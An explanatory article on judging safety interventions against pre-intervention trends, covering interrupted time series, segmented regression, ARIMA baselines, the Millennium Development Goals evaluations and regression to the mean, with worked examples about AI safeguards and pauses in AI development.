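# Pre-intervention trends as baselines for judging whether a safety intervention worked

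## What does it mean to judge a safety measure against the trend before it?

A pre-intervention trend is the direction and speed at which a metric was moving before someone acted to change it. Researchers in health policy and economics have long used such trends to judge measures that reach a whole population at once, such as a national smoking ban, because these leave no unaffected group for comparison. The same reasoning now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). After a developer adds a safeguard to an AI system, or a company delays training its next model, people ask whether some metric has departed from its earlier trend. They use that trend to estimate what the metric would have been if the developer or company had done nothing.

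Researchers call that unseen value the counterfactual. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, describes it as an alternative history that exists only in the mind, neither past nor future. An analyst can estimate it with a trend baseline, which projects the rate of change from before the intervention forward. A study that compares later observations with such a projection is called an interrupted time series.

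The counterfactual and the baseline are easy to confuse. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, define the counterfactual as the scenario in which the intervention never happened and the old trend continues unchanged. But a trend can change without an intervention, and then even a carefully drawn projection won't match what would have happened without the intervention. *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends a dashed line for the projection, so that readers can see that it extends the earlier trend and is not based on later observations.

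In AI, the metric usually measures either capability, meaning what AI systems can do, or misbehaviour, meaning how often they do what they should not, such as how many rules they break per 1,000 sessions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* studies the pace of progress using a capability metric, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. A safeguard should lower a misbehaviour metric, but a pause in AI development will rarely lower a capability metric, because existing models keep their abilities. At best, the score will rise more slowly than it would have without the pause. Scores will therefore nearly always be higher after a pause than before it, and an analyst can find a slowdown only by comparing them with a baseline that also rises.

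### An invented safeguard

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and tracks its rule violations per 1,000 sessions. Over six months, the monthly figures are 40, 38, 36, 34, 32 and 30. The company then adds a safeguard, such as a second model that screens each action before the agent takes it. Over the next three months, the figures are 25, 23 and 21.

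The count was already dropping by 2 a month before the safeguard was introduced. If that had continued, the next three months would have shown 28, 26 and 24, an average of 26. The observed counts were 3 lower in every month, so a reduction of 3 can be attributed to the safeguard. Simply comparing the average for the six months before (35) with the average for the three months after (23) would suggest a reduction of 12, but 9 of that comes from the earlier trend.

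Comparing averages also assumes a counterfactual, though few people who make the comparison would defend it. Crediting the safeguard with a reduction of 12 assumes that the count would otherwise have averaged 35, which means it would have jumped back up from 30 in the sixth month. Nothing in the first six months suggests such a jump.

Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015) raise the same objection in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*. In 2004 the UK government began to pay general practices for meeting clinical targets. Quality standards for some of the conditions, including diabetes, had come out by 2001, so care may well have been improving already, and a before-and-after comparison would have attributed any such improvement to the payments. Measured against the earlier trend, the scheme had an effect on care for diabetes and asthma by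 its third year, but none on care for heart disease. That analysis had only two time points before the scheme, 1998 and 2003, and Kontopantelis and colleagues note that two points cannot show whether the earlier trend was linear.

### Changes in level and changes in slope

The invented safeguard produces a change in level, which is an immediate shift at the intervention. Afterward the count keeps falling by 2 a month, but from a lower start. A change in slope is a lasting difference in the rate of change. If the last three months had run 27, 23 and 19, they would still average 23, which is 3 below the projected average. But the count would be falling by 4 a month, so the gap would widen from 1 to 3 to 5. The difference is large for a company deciding whether to keep the safeguard. If each pattern held for six months, the change in level would still reduce violations by 3 per 1,000 sessions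 in the sixth month, while the change in slope would reduce them by 11.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, illustrate a change in level with a series that rises by one at each step. It runs from 2 to 12 before the intervention and from 10 to 18 after it. The trend would have put the first value after the intervention at 13, so that value and every later one are 3 lower than the trend implied. Yet the average rises from 7 to 14, and someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the intervention had doubled the outcome. When a metric is already rising, a before-and-after comparison can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

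Level and slope can also change in opposite directions. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* takes 2017 as the break in a national series on child anaemia. Prevalence immediately dropped to 4.43 percentage points below the projected trend. It then rose by 0.35 points a year, while the projection fell by 0.09, and by 2024 it was only 1.35 points below the projection. An evaluation based on the first year would therefore have found a much larger improvement than one based on the eighth. The 2024 result also depends on the choice of break year. If the break is set a year earlier or later, prevalence in 2024 is above the projection.

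### The assumption that the old trend would have continued

The figure of 3 in the invented example depends on the assumption that violations would have kept falling by 2 a month without the safeguard. According to Kontopantelis and colleagues, the method's key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued unchanged and that no outside factor was systematically affecting the metric. Varying the assumed rate while keeping the nine observed months the same shows how much the figure depends on this assumption.

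| Assumed path without the safeguard | Months 7, 8 and 9 on that path | Average effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3 a month | 27, 24, 21 | 1 fewer violation |
| Falls by 2 a month (the old trend) | 28, 26, 24 | 3 fewer |
| Falls by 1 a month | 29, 28, 27 | 5 fewer |
| Stays at 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 7 fewer |

More data will not settle which row is right. If the tenth month comes in at 19, the company learns a little more about the agent's behavior with the safeguard in place, but that figure is compatible with all four rows. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, so nobody can observe the effect. His example is a light switch. A person who flicks it feels sure how the room would have looked otherwise, but would lose that confidence if the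 lamp had been going on and off beforehand for no apparent reason. Holland calls the underlying assumption temporal stability, which means that the response does not depend on when it is measured. A trend baseline needs a similar assumption, but about the rate of change rather than the response itself.

The company could switch the safeguard off in month ten. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list such a withdrawal among the ways to strengthen the design. If the counts then jumped back towards the earlier trend, that would be good evidence that the safeguard had been having an effect in month ten. But users may have changed their habits by then, and engineers may have fixed other faults, so we still wouldn't know what the counts in months seven to nine would have been without the safeguard.

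Checks on the earlier data also cannot establish what would have happened without the intervention. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) covers a related method, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It proposes extrapolating only if the two groups' earlier trends were similar enough, but acknowledges that the assumption behind this extrapolation concerns averages nobody can observe and so cannot be tested. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) makes much the same point about interventions that affect everyone at once. An analyst can hope to estimate the expected value of the metric without the intervention, but not the value that would actually have occurred, which also depends on chance events that month.

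Some baselines are more doubtful than others, and people who know the setting can often say what would break the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The obvious danger is another change at about the same time. For example, the company might release a new version of the agent in month seven, customers might start giving it riskier work, or staff might change how they count violations. Lopez Bernal and colleagues discuss Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 per cent. They name a new blood test for such events, which Italian hospitals had been adopting since 2000, as one of the other possible influences.

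People may also act before the official date. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) requires that the coming intervention not affect earlier outcomes. Where this is in doubt, it suggests that analysts move the starting date back, for instance to the day of the first proposal. If the company's engineers tidied up the agent in months five and six because they knew the safeguard was coming, part of the whole effort's benefit would be counted in the old trend, and the figure of 3 would be too low. Kontopantelis and colleagues set aside the year before the UK payments began because practices already had information about the targets.

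The assumption that the earlier trend would have continued is weaker over longer periods. Cho argues that new influences become more likely as the projection lengthens, so shorter windows after an intervention are more credible. In the invented example, a three-month projection is easier to believe than a twelve-month one, and the trend cannot continue past fifteen months, because a count that starts at 30 and falls by 2 a month will have reached zero.

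Writers on time series also warn of autocorrelation, which can mean two things here. Persistence of rates is the correlation between the rate of change in one period and the rate in the next, and where it is weak, the past rate is a poor predictor of the future one. Residual autocorrelation is the correlation between successive deviations from a fitted trend, and it affects the margin of error around the projection. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise testing and correcting for residual autocorrelation, but doing so does not show that the old rate would have lasted.

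### Decisions that rest on the baseline

Safeguards have drawbacks, and the baseline determines how much benefit a developer seems to get in return. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same AI model, the automatic filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless requests. Suppose the invented safeguard wrongly stops 12 legitimate sessions in every 1,000. If it prevents 12 violations per 1,000 sessions, it interrupts one legitimate session for each violation prevented. If it prevents only 3, it interrupts four for each, and the company might reasonably look for something better.

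The same question applies to pauses, on a larger scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. In principle, a single delay followed by work at the old speed should lower the level of a rising capability metric once, while a wait after every such model should lower its slope.

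Lotz also reports that OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, so an analyst who credits Anthropic with a slowdown in early 2027 would have to separate the effects of the two companies' decisions. The result also depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, progress during a pause could look fast compared with the average of earlier years, suggesting that the pause had failed, but slow compared with the pace of that summer. His hope that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities also relies on comparing what happens with and without a slowdown, when only one of the two will occur.

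The remaining decision concerns whether AI is speeding up its own development. Here the intervention is the use of AI in AI research, and the counterfactual is progress without that help. In its September system card, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's ability to accelerate the company's work is "in line with current trends". In July, Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". A recent trend is a problematic baseline because it already includes the help that earlier models gave, so a new model could match the trend and still be speeding up research considerably. A clear departure from the trend would also be ambiguous, since more computing power or more researchers can speed up progress too.

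## How is a past rate of change turned into a baseline?

In the invented example, violations fell by exactly 2 every month, so anyone could extend the trend by hand. Real counts fluctuate, so an analyst has to choose a line or curve that describes them well enough, decide which of its features would have continued without the intervention, and measure how far later observations depart from the extended trend.

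### Segmented regression

The most common method fits a straight line to the period before the intervention and lets it shift or bend afterwards. Bottomley, Scott and Isham (2019), in *Analysing Interrupted Time Series with a Control*, write the model as follows, apart from the order of the terms:

yₜ = α + γt + β₁xₜ + β₂xₜ(t − T) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the metric at time t, T is the time of the intervention, and xₜ is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on. Before the intervention, the two terms containing xₜ are zero, which leaves the line α + γt, where α is the line's height at time zero and γ is the old rate of change. This line, extended past T, is the trend baseline. β₁ is the gap between the metric and the baseline at T, or the change in level. β₂ is how much that gap changes in each later period, or the change in slope. The error term εₜ contains everything else that moves the metric,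 and its correlation from one period to the next matters for the standard errors.

Subtracting the baseline from the fitted line gives the effect at any later date:

effect at time t = β₁ + β₂(t − T)

In the version of the invented safeguard where the counts for months seven to nine were 27, 23 and 19, the old line is 42 − 2t and T is 7. The count is 1 violation below the old line in month seven, and the gap widens by 2 a month, so β₁ is −1 and β₂ is −2. In month twelve the effect is −1 + (−2 × 5) = −11, or 11 fewer violations. Whenever β₂ is not zero, an evaluation that reports a single effect needs to give the date it applies to.

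Some analysts multiply xₜ by t instead of (t − T). The fitted line is the same, but β₁ then measures the gap at time zero, long before the intervention. In the example, β₁ would be +13, and a reader who took it for the immediate effect would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had added 13 violations.

According to Bottomley and colleagues, segmented regression is popular because it is easy to fit and interpret, but its straight-line baseline is often hard to justify.

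### ARIMA and Bayesian structural time series

Other methods allow the trend to change over time. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model predicts each value from the ones shortly before it. Three numbers define the model, as an online textbook chapter by QuaRCS Lab explains: p is the number of past values in the model, q is the number of past forecast errors, and d is the number of times the analyst replaces the series with the differences between successive values.

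The assumption about the future path depends mostly on d. The simplest model with d = 1 projects the last value forward. In the invented example, it would hold violations at 30, giving an estimated effect of 7 fewer violations. Adding a constant to that model continues the average past change, a fall of 2 a month, so the estimated effect is again 3. With d = 2 and no constant, the forecast eventually follows a straight line at roughly the most recent rate of change, even if that rate was unusual.

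A Bayesian structural time series model splits the metric into parts, typically a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern. In the common version, the level moves each month by the current slope plus a random amount, and the slope itself changes by a random amount. The central forecast therefore continues the latest estimated slope, much as an ARIMA model with d = 2 does, but the range of possible paths widens quickly because the slope could drift either way. The analyst states in advance how much drift seems plausible, then updates that judgement using the data. If the model allows no drift in the slope, the forecast is close to a straight line. In a variant, the slope tends to return to a long-run average. Analysts can also add series from places the intervention did not reach, which makes the projection less dependent on the metric's own past.

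### Two projections for California

In November 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, a tobacco law that raised the cigarette tax from 1 January 1989. QuaRCS Lab projects the state's cigarette sales per person in two ways, both from the 19 annual figures for 1970 to 1988.

The first projection is a straight line that falls by about 1.8 packs a year. Between 1989 and 2000, actual sales were on average 28.3 packs a year below it. Average sales were about 56 packs lower in the twelve years after the law than in the nineteen years before it, and the old trend accounts for roughly half of that drop.

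The second projection is an ARIMA model chosen by a criterion that rewards a close fit to the earlier data and penalises complexity. QuaRCS Lab reports that this criterion typically selects a model with d = 2, and that actual sales were then about 4.5 packs a year above the projection, which, taken literally, would mean the law increased smoking. The printed output of the chapter's code shows a failed fit, so only the chapter's text supports this figure, and it deserves less confidence than the first projection's. The two projections disagree because the ARIMA model carries forward the steeper fall in sales of the late 1980s, whereas the straight line carries forward the average fall over all nineteen years.

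QuaRCS Lab calls the positive estimate plainly wrong, and most people would agree, since a higher tax gives smokers no reason to buy more. That judgement comes from knowledge of taxes, and nothing in the 19 figures supports it. The selection criterion couldn't help either, because it measures how well a model fits the years before the law, not how well it forecasts the twelve years after.

### Window, scale and shape

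The length of the pre-period can matter as much as the choice of model. A long pre-period averages out noise but may include years when conditions were different, while a short one is closer to the intervention but can be dominated by a few unusual months. Suppose the company with the invented safeguard finds records for six earlier months, all showing 40 violations per 1,000 sessions. A line fitted to all twelve months falls by only 0.9 a month, and its projection for months seven to nine averages 31. Against that baseline, the safeguard seems to prevent nearly 8 violations per 1,000 sessions instead of 3. The six-month line is the better guide if the recent decline came from a lasting improvement, but the twelve-month line may be better if the decline was a temporary run of good months.

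The analyst next chooses a scale. A linear baseline assumes that the metric changes by the same amount each period, and a logarithmic one assumes that it changes by the same percentage. If violations fell from 40 to 30 in five months, they fell by 2 a month, or by 5.6 per cent a month. For the next three months the logarithmic baseline gives 28.3, 26.7 and 25.2, close to the linear 28, 26 and 24. But fifteen months after the safeguard, the linear baseline has reached zero and the logarithmic one is still at about 12.7. On a logarithmic scale, β₁ + β₂(t − T) is the logarithm of a ratio, so the effect is a percentage of the baseline rather than a number of violations.

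Some metrics also have a ceiling. If an AI system passes 80 per cent of a test's items one year and 90 per cent the next, a linear trend gives 100 per cent in the third year and 110 in the fourth. A logarithmic trend already exceeds 100 per cent in the third year. A linear trend in the log-odds always stays below 100 per cent. The odds are the share passed divided by the share failed, so they rise from 4 to 9, and the log-odds are their logarithm. A constant change in the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor each year, here 2.25, which gives 95.3 per cent in the third year and 97.9 in the fourth. For a rare event, such as violations in 3 per cent of sessions, log-odds and logarithms give almost the same projection, because the share of sessions without a violation barely changes.

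The analyst must also decide whether the effect is a jump or a change in slope. A jump-only model leaves out β₂ and so assumes the same slope before and after the intervention. The later observations then help determine the slope of the baseline, so part of any change in slope is attributed to the old trend. Fitted to the series that ends in 27, 23 and 19, the jump-only model gives an estimate of a constant reduction of 2.1 violations, although the actual gap had reached 5 by month nine.

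Whether an effect looks like a jump or a bend also depends on the scale of the baseline. The original safeguard, with counts of 25, 23 and 21, kept violations exactly 3 below the linear baseline, which is a pure jump. Against the percentage baseline, the same counts are 12 per cent too low in month seven and 17 per cent too low in month nine, which looks like a jump followed by a bend. Where an intervention takes time to reach full strength, Bottomley and colleagues suggest separate terms for the roll-out and the period after it. They recommend choosing among such models mainly by biological plausibility, not statistical fit. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is to choose by how the safeguard works. A filter that a company switches on for every session should cause a jump, while a reporting scheme that helps engineers find faults should cause a bend.

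### The Millennium Development Goals

Evaluators faced all of these choices when they judged the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), eight goals for reducing poverty, disease and other hardships by 2015. The goals followed a declaration that leaders of 189 countries adopted at the United Nations in September 2000. Because so few countries were outside the effort, evaluators mostly compared progress after 2000 with progress before it.

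McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, did this for developing countries, where deaths before the age of five fell from 100 per 1,000 live births in 1990 to 47 in 2015. They measured mortality in percentages, reasoning that further gains need more advanced medicine as death rates fall. Basic immunisation might cut a rate of 200 to 160, but going from 10 to 8, also a fall of 20 per cent, probably takes sophisticated care for newborns. McArthur and Rasmussen's *Online Supplementary Appendix* (2017) gives the annual rate of progress as:

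r = 1 − (m_end / m_start)^(1/n)

In this formula m_start and m_end are the death rates at the beginning and end of a period of n years. If a country's rate fell from 100 to 80 between 1990 and 2000, r is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2 per cent a year. The counterfactual applies that old rate to the years that follow:

counterfactual after n years = m × (1 − r_pre)^n

where m is now the death rate at the start of the MDG period and r_pre is the annual rate of progress before it. After fifteen more years the country would have been at 57 deaths per 1,000. Suppose the actual figure was 45, with 90,000 child deaths that year. At a rate of 57 there would have been about 27 per cent more deaths, so faster progress saved roughly 24,500 lives in that year. McArthur and Rasmussen add up such figures over all years and countries.

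The study used two pre-periods. Counterfactual A extends each country's child mortality trend from 1990 to 2000, and Counterfactual B extends its trend from 1996 to 2001. B was included as a more conservative test, because progress had been unusually slow in the early 1990s and some recovery might have come anyway. Faster progress saved 17.3 million children under Counterfactual A and about half as many, 8.8 million, under Counterfactual B. In the average low-income country, child mortality fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the first pre-period and 3.2 per cent a year in the second, compared with 4.3 per cent afterwards. In middle-income countries, the result changed from a slight acceleration under A to a slight slowdown under B, though neither was distinguishable from zero.

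Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* reports that, with later data and other causes of death included, the total was 20.9 to 30.3 million extra lives saved. These were 9.7 to 18.7 million children, 0.4 to 0.66 million mothers, 7.7 million people saved from HIV/AIDS and about 3.2 million saved from tuberculosis.

McArthur and Rasmussen warn in their earlier paper that the ends of this range are separate estimates based on different assumptions, not variations around a mean. Only part of the range comes from projected trends. In that paper, the HIV/AIDS figure came from a United Nations estimate of deaths averted by treatment, and the tuberculosis figure assumed that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2001 level. With a flat baseline like this, all of any later decline counts as faster progress, including any part that was already under way.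 The choice between 1990–2000 and 1996–2001 affected only the figures for children and mothers.

Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010) had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured*. For each country they took a value from around 1990, one from 2000 to 2003 and the most recent available, usually from 2007 or earlier, and checked whether the average yearly change was larger after the middle value than before it. Only 5 of 24 indicators showed faster improvement in more than half of the countries. Access to clean water improved in 78 per cent of countries but improved faster than before in only 34 per cent. For under-five mortality the figures were 96 and 32 per cent.

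Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, estimated when any acceleration began instead of fixing the intervention at 2000. He fitted a segmented model to the logarithm of each indicator 17 times, with the break in a different year from 1992 to 2008, and kept the year that fitted best. He argued that an acceleration that began in 2000 or earlier could not be a result of activities that followed the Millennium Declaration. Of 19 indicators across all developing countries, 10 showed no significant change, 6 had accelerated by 2000, 2 had slowed down, and only 1, the burden of debt payments, accelerated later. When he removed a few countries with an outsized influence on the results, 2 indicators accelerated after 2000 and 5 slowed down.

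### Why the evaluations disagree

All three evaluations cover under-five mortality, so their methods are easiest to compare there.

| Evaluation | Earlier period | Scale | Finding on under-five mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein | About 1990 to 2000–2003 | Linear | 32% of 194 countries accelerated |
| Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein | 1990–2000 | Logarithmic | 51% of 192 countries accelerated |
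| Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein | 1970–2000 | Logarithmic | 44% of 152 countries accelerated |
| Friedman | 1990 to the best-fitting break | Logarithmic | Acceleration from 2000, or from 1997 in the poorest countries |
| McArthur and Rasmussen | 1990–2000 | Percentage | 17.3 million more children survived |
| McArthur and Rasmussen | 1996–2001 | Percentage | 8.8 million more children survived |

The choice of scale explains at least part of the gap between 32 and 51 per cent. If a country cuts its child death rate by 4 per cent every year, the fall in deaths per 1,000 births gets smaller each year, which looks like a slowdown on a linear scale. The logarithmic figures also use a different data source and a fixed middle year, which may also contribute to the gap.

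Counting countries also measures something different from counting lives. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein weight all countries equally, including rich ones. The United States counts as a failure to accelerate because its progress slowed from 3.5 per cent a year in the 1990s to 0.7 per cent after 2000, although the goals were not really aimed at American child mortality. In sub-Saharan Africa, 63 per cent of countries accelerated even by their linear method. McArthur and Rasmussen count lives, so large countries with high death rates have the most weight. Nigeria alone accounts for about 1 million of the 8.8 million.

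Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein also had data for only the first few years after the declaration, and the United Nations later revised its mortality estimates. In 2010 it put the 2009 rate for developing countries at 66 deaths per 1,000 births. By 2015 it had lowered its 2009 estimate to 58. A study that used the older estimates would have found less progress after 2000, whatever its method.

McArthur and Rasmussen disagree with Friedman about what a break in the trend means. They argue that the year in which progress starts to speed up is a poor test. If progress slows to an unusual low in 1995, recovers, and then settles at twice its former rate after 2005, a search for the turning point will pick 1995 and miss the more important fact that the later rate is unprecedented. They also criticise his use of HIV prevalence, which does not show whether infected people live or die. In his analysis,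 the improvement begins in 1997, several years before the large international treatment programmes that kept millions of patients alive.

These objections are fair, but they don't rebut his point about timing. If child mortality in the poorest countries was already falling faster from 1997, the average rate for 1990 to 2000 understates how fast it was falling by the time of the declaration. Counterfactual A then counts some of that earlier acceleration as a gain of the MDG period. The drop from 17.3 to 8.8 million when the pre-period starts in 1996 is what one would expect in that case. For developing countries as a whole, however, Friedman's verdict on child mortality depends on a single year. His best-fitting break is 2000, and a break in 2001 would have moved the acceleration to the other side of his dividing line.

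Both sides make more modest causal claims than the headline numbers suggest. McArthur and Rasmussen do not test causality statistically, and their estimate of 20.9 to 30.3 million lives saved covers all lives saved by faster progress, whatever caused it. Friedman accepts that the goals may have sustained earlier accelerations or prevented slowdowns. If progress would otherwise have slowed after 2000, a country that only kept up its old rate may still have benefited from the goals, but a baseline that extends the old rate would show no effect.

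## What if the past rate of change says little about the next one?

Most evaluators of the Millennium Development Goals compared progress after 2000 with an earlier rate of progress. That rate is a good baseline only if countries that improve quickly in one period also tend to improve quickly in the next. When this tendency, called persistence of rates, is weak, an analyst can do better by projecting an average rate instead of the recent one. Simple algebra gives the threshold.

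### When an average beats the old rate

Call the rate of change before the intervention g₁, and the rate that would have followed without the intervention g₂. Suppose that both have mean μ and variance σ², and that the correlation between them is ρ. An analyst who knows the old rate can start from the mean and add a fraction w of the old rate's distance from it:

predicted rate = μ + w(g₁ − μ)

If w is 1, the prediction is the old rate itself, which is what a trend baseline projects. If w is 0, the prediction is the mean. For any w, the expected squared error is:

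expected squared error = σ²(1 − 2ρw + w²)

In the brackets, the 1 is the variation in the next rate. The w² is the error added by relying on an old rate that was itself partly luck, and 2ρw is the benefit of whatever the two rates have in common. The total is smallest when w equals ρ.

| Baseline | w | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The old rate, g₁ | 1 | 2σ²(1 − ρ) |
| The mean, μ | 0 | σ² |
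| The best linear forecast, μ + ρ(g₁ − μ) | ρ | σ²(1 − ρ²) |

The old rate therefore predicts better than the mean only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which requires a correlation above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.4, the old rate contains some information about the next one, but projecting it unchanged does worse than using the mean, because on average only 40 per cent of its distance from the mean will last.

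### A pause that does nothing

Suppose an AI capability index rises by 15 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between one year's rise and the next is 0.2. One year it rises by 25 points, and the government then orders a pause in AI development. Without the pause, the best prediction for the next year's rise would be 15 + 0.2 × (25 − 15), or 17 points. If the pause has no effect, the index will rise by about 17 points, and an analyst who projected another 25-point rise will report a slowdown of 8 points.

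Even a useless pause would be likely to look successful. If the yearly rises follow a normal distribution, the next one will be below 25 about 95 per cent of the time. A policy that sped progress up by 5 points a year would, on average, be followed by a rise of 22, which would look like a modest slowdown. After an unusually slow year, a useless pause would tend to look harmful instead. If the index had risen by only 5 points, the best prediction for the next rise would be 13, and the pause would seem to have sped progress up by 8.

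Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can happen without anything pushing the rate back down. A rise of 25 points was probably due in part to good luck, and good luck is no more likely than usual in the following year. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, a paper on national economic growth, the economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) compare it to the supposed curse of appearing on the cover of *Time*, after which public figures often suffer a career reversal. People get on the cover when they are doing exceptionally well, so most of them have further to fall than to rise.

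If interventions began on random dates, these false effects would cancel out on average, because the old rate would be too low about as often as it was too high. But people usually intervene because something has just happened. Suppose the government orders a pause whenever the index has risen by more than 20 points in a year. With the same normal distribution, the old rate in those years averages 22.6 and the next rate 16.5, so pauses that do nothing appear to slow progress by 6.1 points a year. Studying fifty such pauses instead of one would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

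Anthropic delayed pretraining after the fast progress that Amodei described, and that earlier pace may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the delay. If the pace was partly due to a lucky run of research results, progress was likely to slow with or without the delay. If it came from a lasting change, such as AI systems doing more of the research, there was no reason to expect a slowdown, and the recent pace would be the fairer baseline. Companies face the same problem when they add a safeguard after a month with unusually many rule violations.

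### The growth of countries

Economists have closely studied whether countries' rates of income growth persist. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, measured how fast output per worker grew in each country in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next was only about 0.1 to 0.3. The factors economists usually credit for growth, such as education, were much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. So a trend may change even when the conditions behind it are stable.

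A smooth chart is weak evidence of a stable trend. The correlation between countries' income per person in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92, even though their growth rates varied a lot in between. Income in any year depends mostly on what a country had already built up, and a decade of growth changes it only modestly. Likewise, this month's score on a capability index will be close to last month's whether or not the pace of progress is steady.

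Pritchett and Summers repeated the exercise with data up to 2010. The correlation between countries' growth rates in adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. It was 0.08 to 0.28 with one decade in between and −0.02 to 0.15 with two. All are well below 0.5, so the average across countries would have been a better forecast than a country's own recent growth. If the variance differs between the two periods, the threshold of 0.5 applies instead to the slope of a line fitted through the old and new rates. Those slopes were 0.2 to 0.4 for adjacent decades, so the conclusion is the same.

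The two forecasts can differ greatly. China's income per person grew by 9.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010. If that had continued, its economy would have grown from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. A regression that Pritchett and Summers fitted to past growth and income levels predicts growth of 5.0 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2033, which would bring the economy to only $21 trillion.

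Professional forecasters also seem to expect growth rates to persist more than they do. In the International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts, an extra percentage point of past growth was associated with 0.48 points of extra predicted growth, compared with only 0.26 points of extra actual growth in the historical record over similar periods.

These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the average predicts growth because, as Pritchett and Summers point out, they use the later decade's actual average, which a forecaster would have to guess. The correlations also measure only how fast countries grow relative to one another. If growth slowed by two percentage points everywhere, the correlations would not change, but every forecast that extended an old rate would be two points too high.

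### Why rates fail to persist

Weak persistence can have several causes, and the right baseline depends on which one is at work.

In the simplest case, a metric has a constant underlying rate of change, and independent shocks push the observed rate above or below it. For countries, Easterly and colleagues found that the largest shocks came from the terms of trade, the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports. In the 1980s, a favourable shift worth 1 per cent of national income a year was associated with 0.85 points of extra growth a year. A long-run average predicts the next rate better than a single period does, because shocks cancel out over time. If the shocks have variance σ², projecting the average of k past periods has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/k), which is 2σ² for one period and 1.1σ² for ten.

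Measurement error can make rates look unstable even when the metric is moving steadily. Suppose a capability index actually rises by 10 points a year, from 100 to 110 to 120, but a flaw in the tests puts the middle score at 114. The measured rise is 14 points in the first year and 6 in the second. If a pause started at the middle date, it would seem to have slowed progress by 8 points a year. The 4-point error counts twice because the two periods share the middle score, so it raises the first rate and lowers the second. If the real rate is constant and the errors are independent with the same variance, the correlation between adjacent measured rates is −0.5.

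An accurate reading can cause the same problem if it reflects something temporary. If a few unusual customers cause a spike in an AI agent's rule violations in the month before a safeguard takes effect, the count will probably fall afterward.

The main remedy for this noise is to measure rates over longer windows. A 4-point error changes a one-year rate by 4 points a year, but a four-year rate by only 1. Fitting a line through all the observations also helps, because the estimate then depends less on the first and last ones. Leaving a gap between the periods removes the shared endpoint and the negative correlation it causes, although noise can still make real persistence hard to detect.

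Easterly and colleagues tested whether measurement error explained their results by leaving a gap of a year or more between the periods. If the shared endpoint had been lowering the correlation, the gap should have raised it, but the correlation stayed the same or fell. Using longer periods did not raise it much either. In data from 23 countries going back to 1870, the correlation between growth in one thirty-year period and the next was only 0.12, though the older figures are less reliable. Measurement error is therefore probably not the main reason that growth rates fail to persist.

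The most difficult case is a trend whose rate changes. Brazil's income per person grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly at all for the next 22 years. In 1980, the recent rate would have been a terrible forecast. The average over the whole 35 years, about 1.9 per cent, describes neither period. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists financial crises, trade wars, conflicts and policy changes as possible causes of such breaks.

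If the underlying rate of change can shift, a series' own past cannot serve as the baseline, because an analyst cannot use it to distinguish the effect of a pause from a slowdown that happened to start at the same time. The analyst needs other evidence, such as a comparable series that the pause did not affect, or direct knowledge of what was driving progress.

Records of similar series can at least show how often such shifts happen. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes in which a country grew by more than 6 per cent a year. Seven were still going when the data ended. Of the other 21, 19 ended with slower growth and two with faster growth. The median episode lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 per cent, close to the world average. But these figures somewhat overstate how fragile fast growth is. The dating method cannot detect episodes shorter than eight years,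 and it marks the end of an episode only where growth changes substantially. The 2.1 per cent therefore describes growth after a large break, not after an average fast decade.

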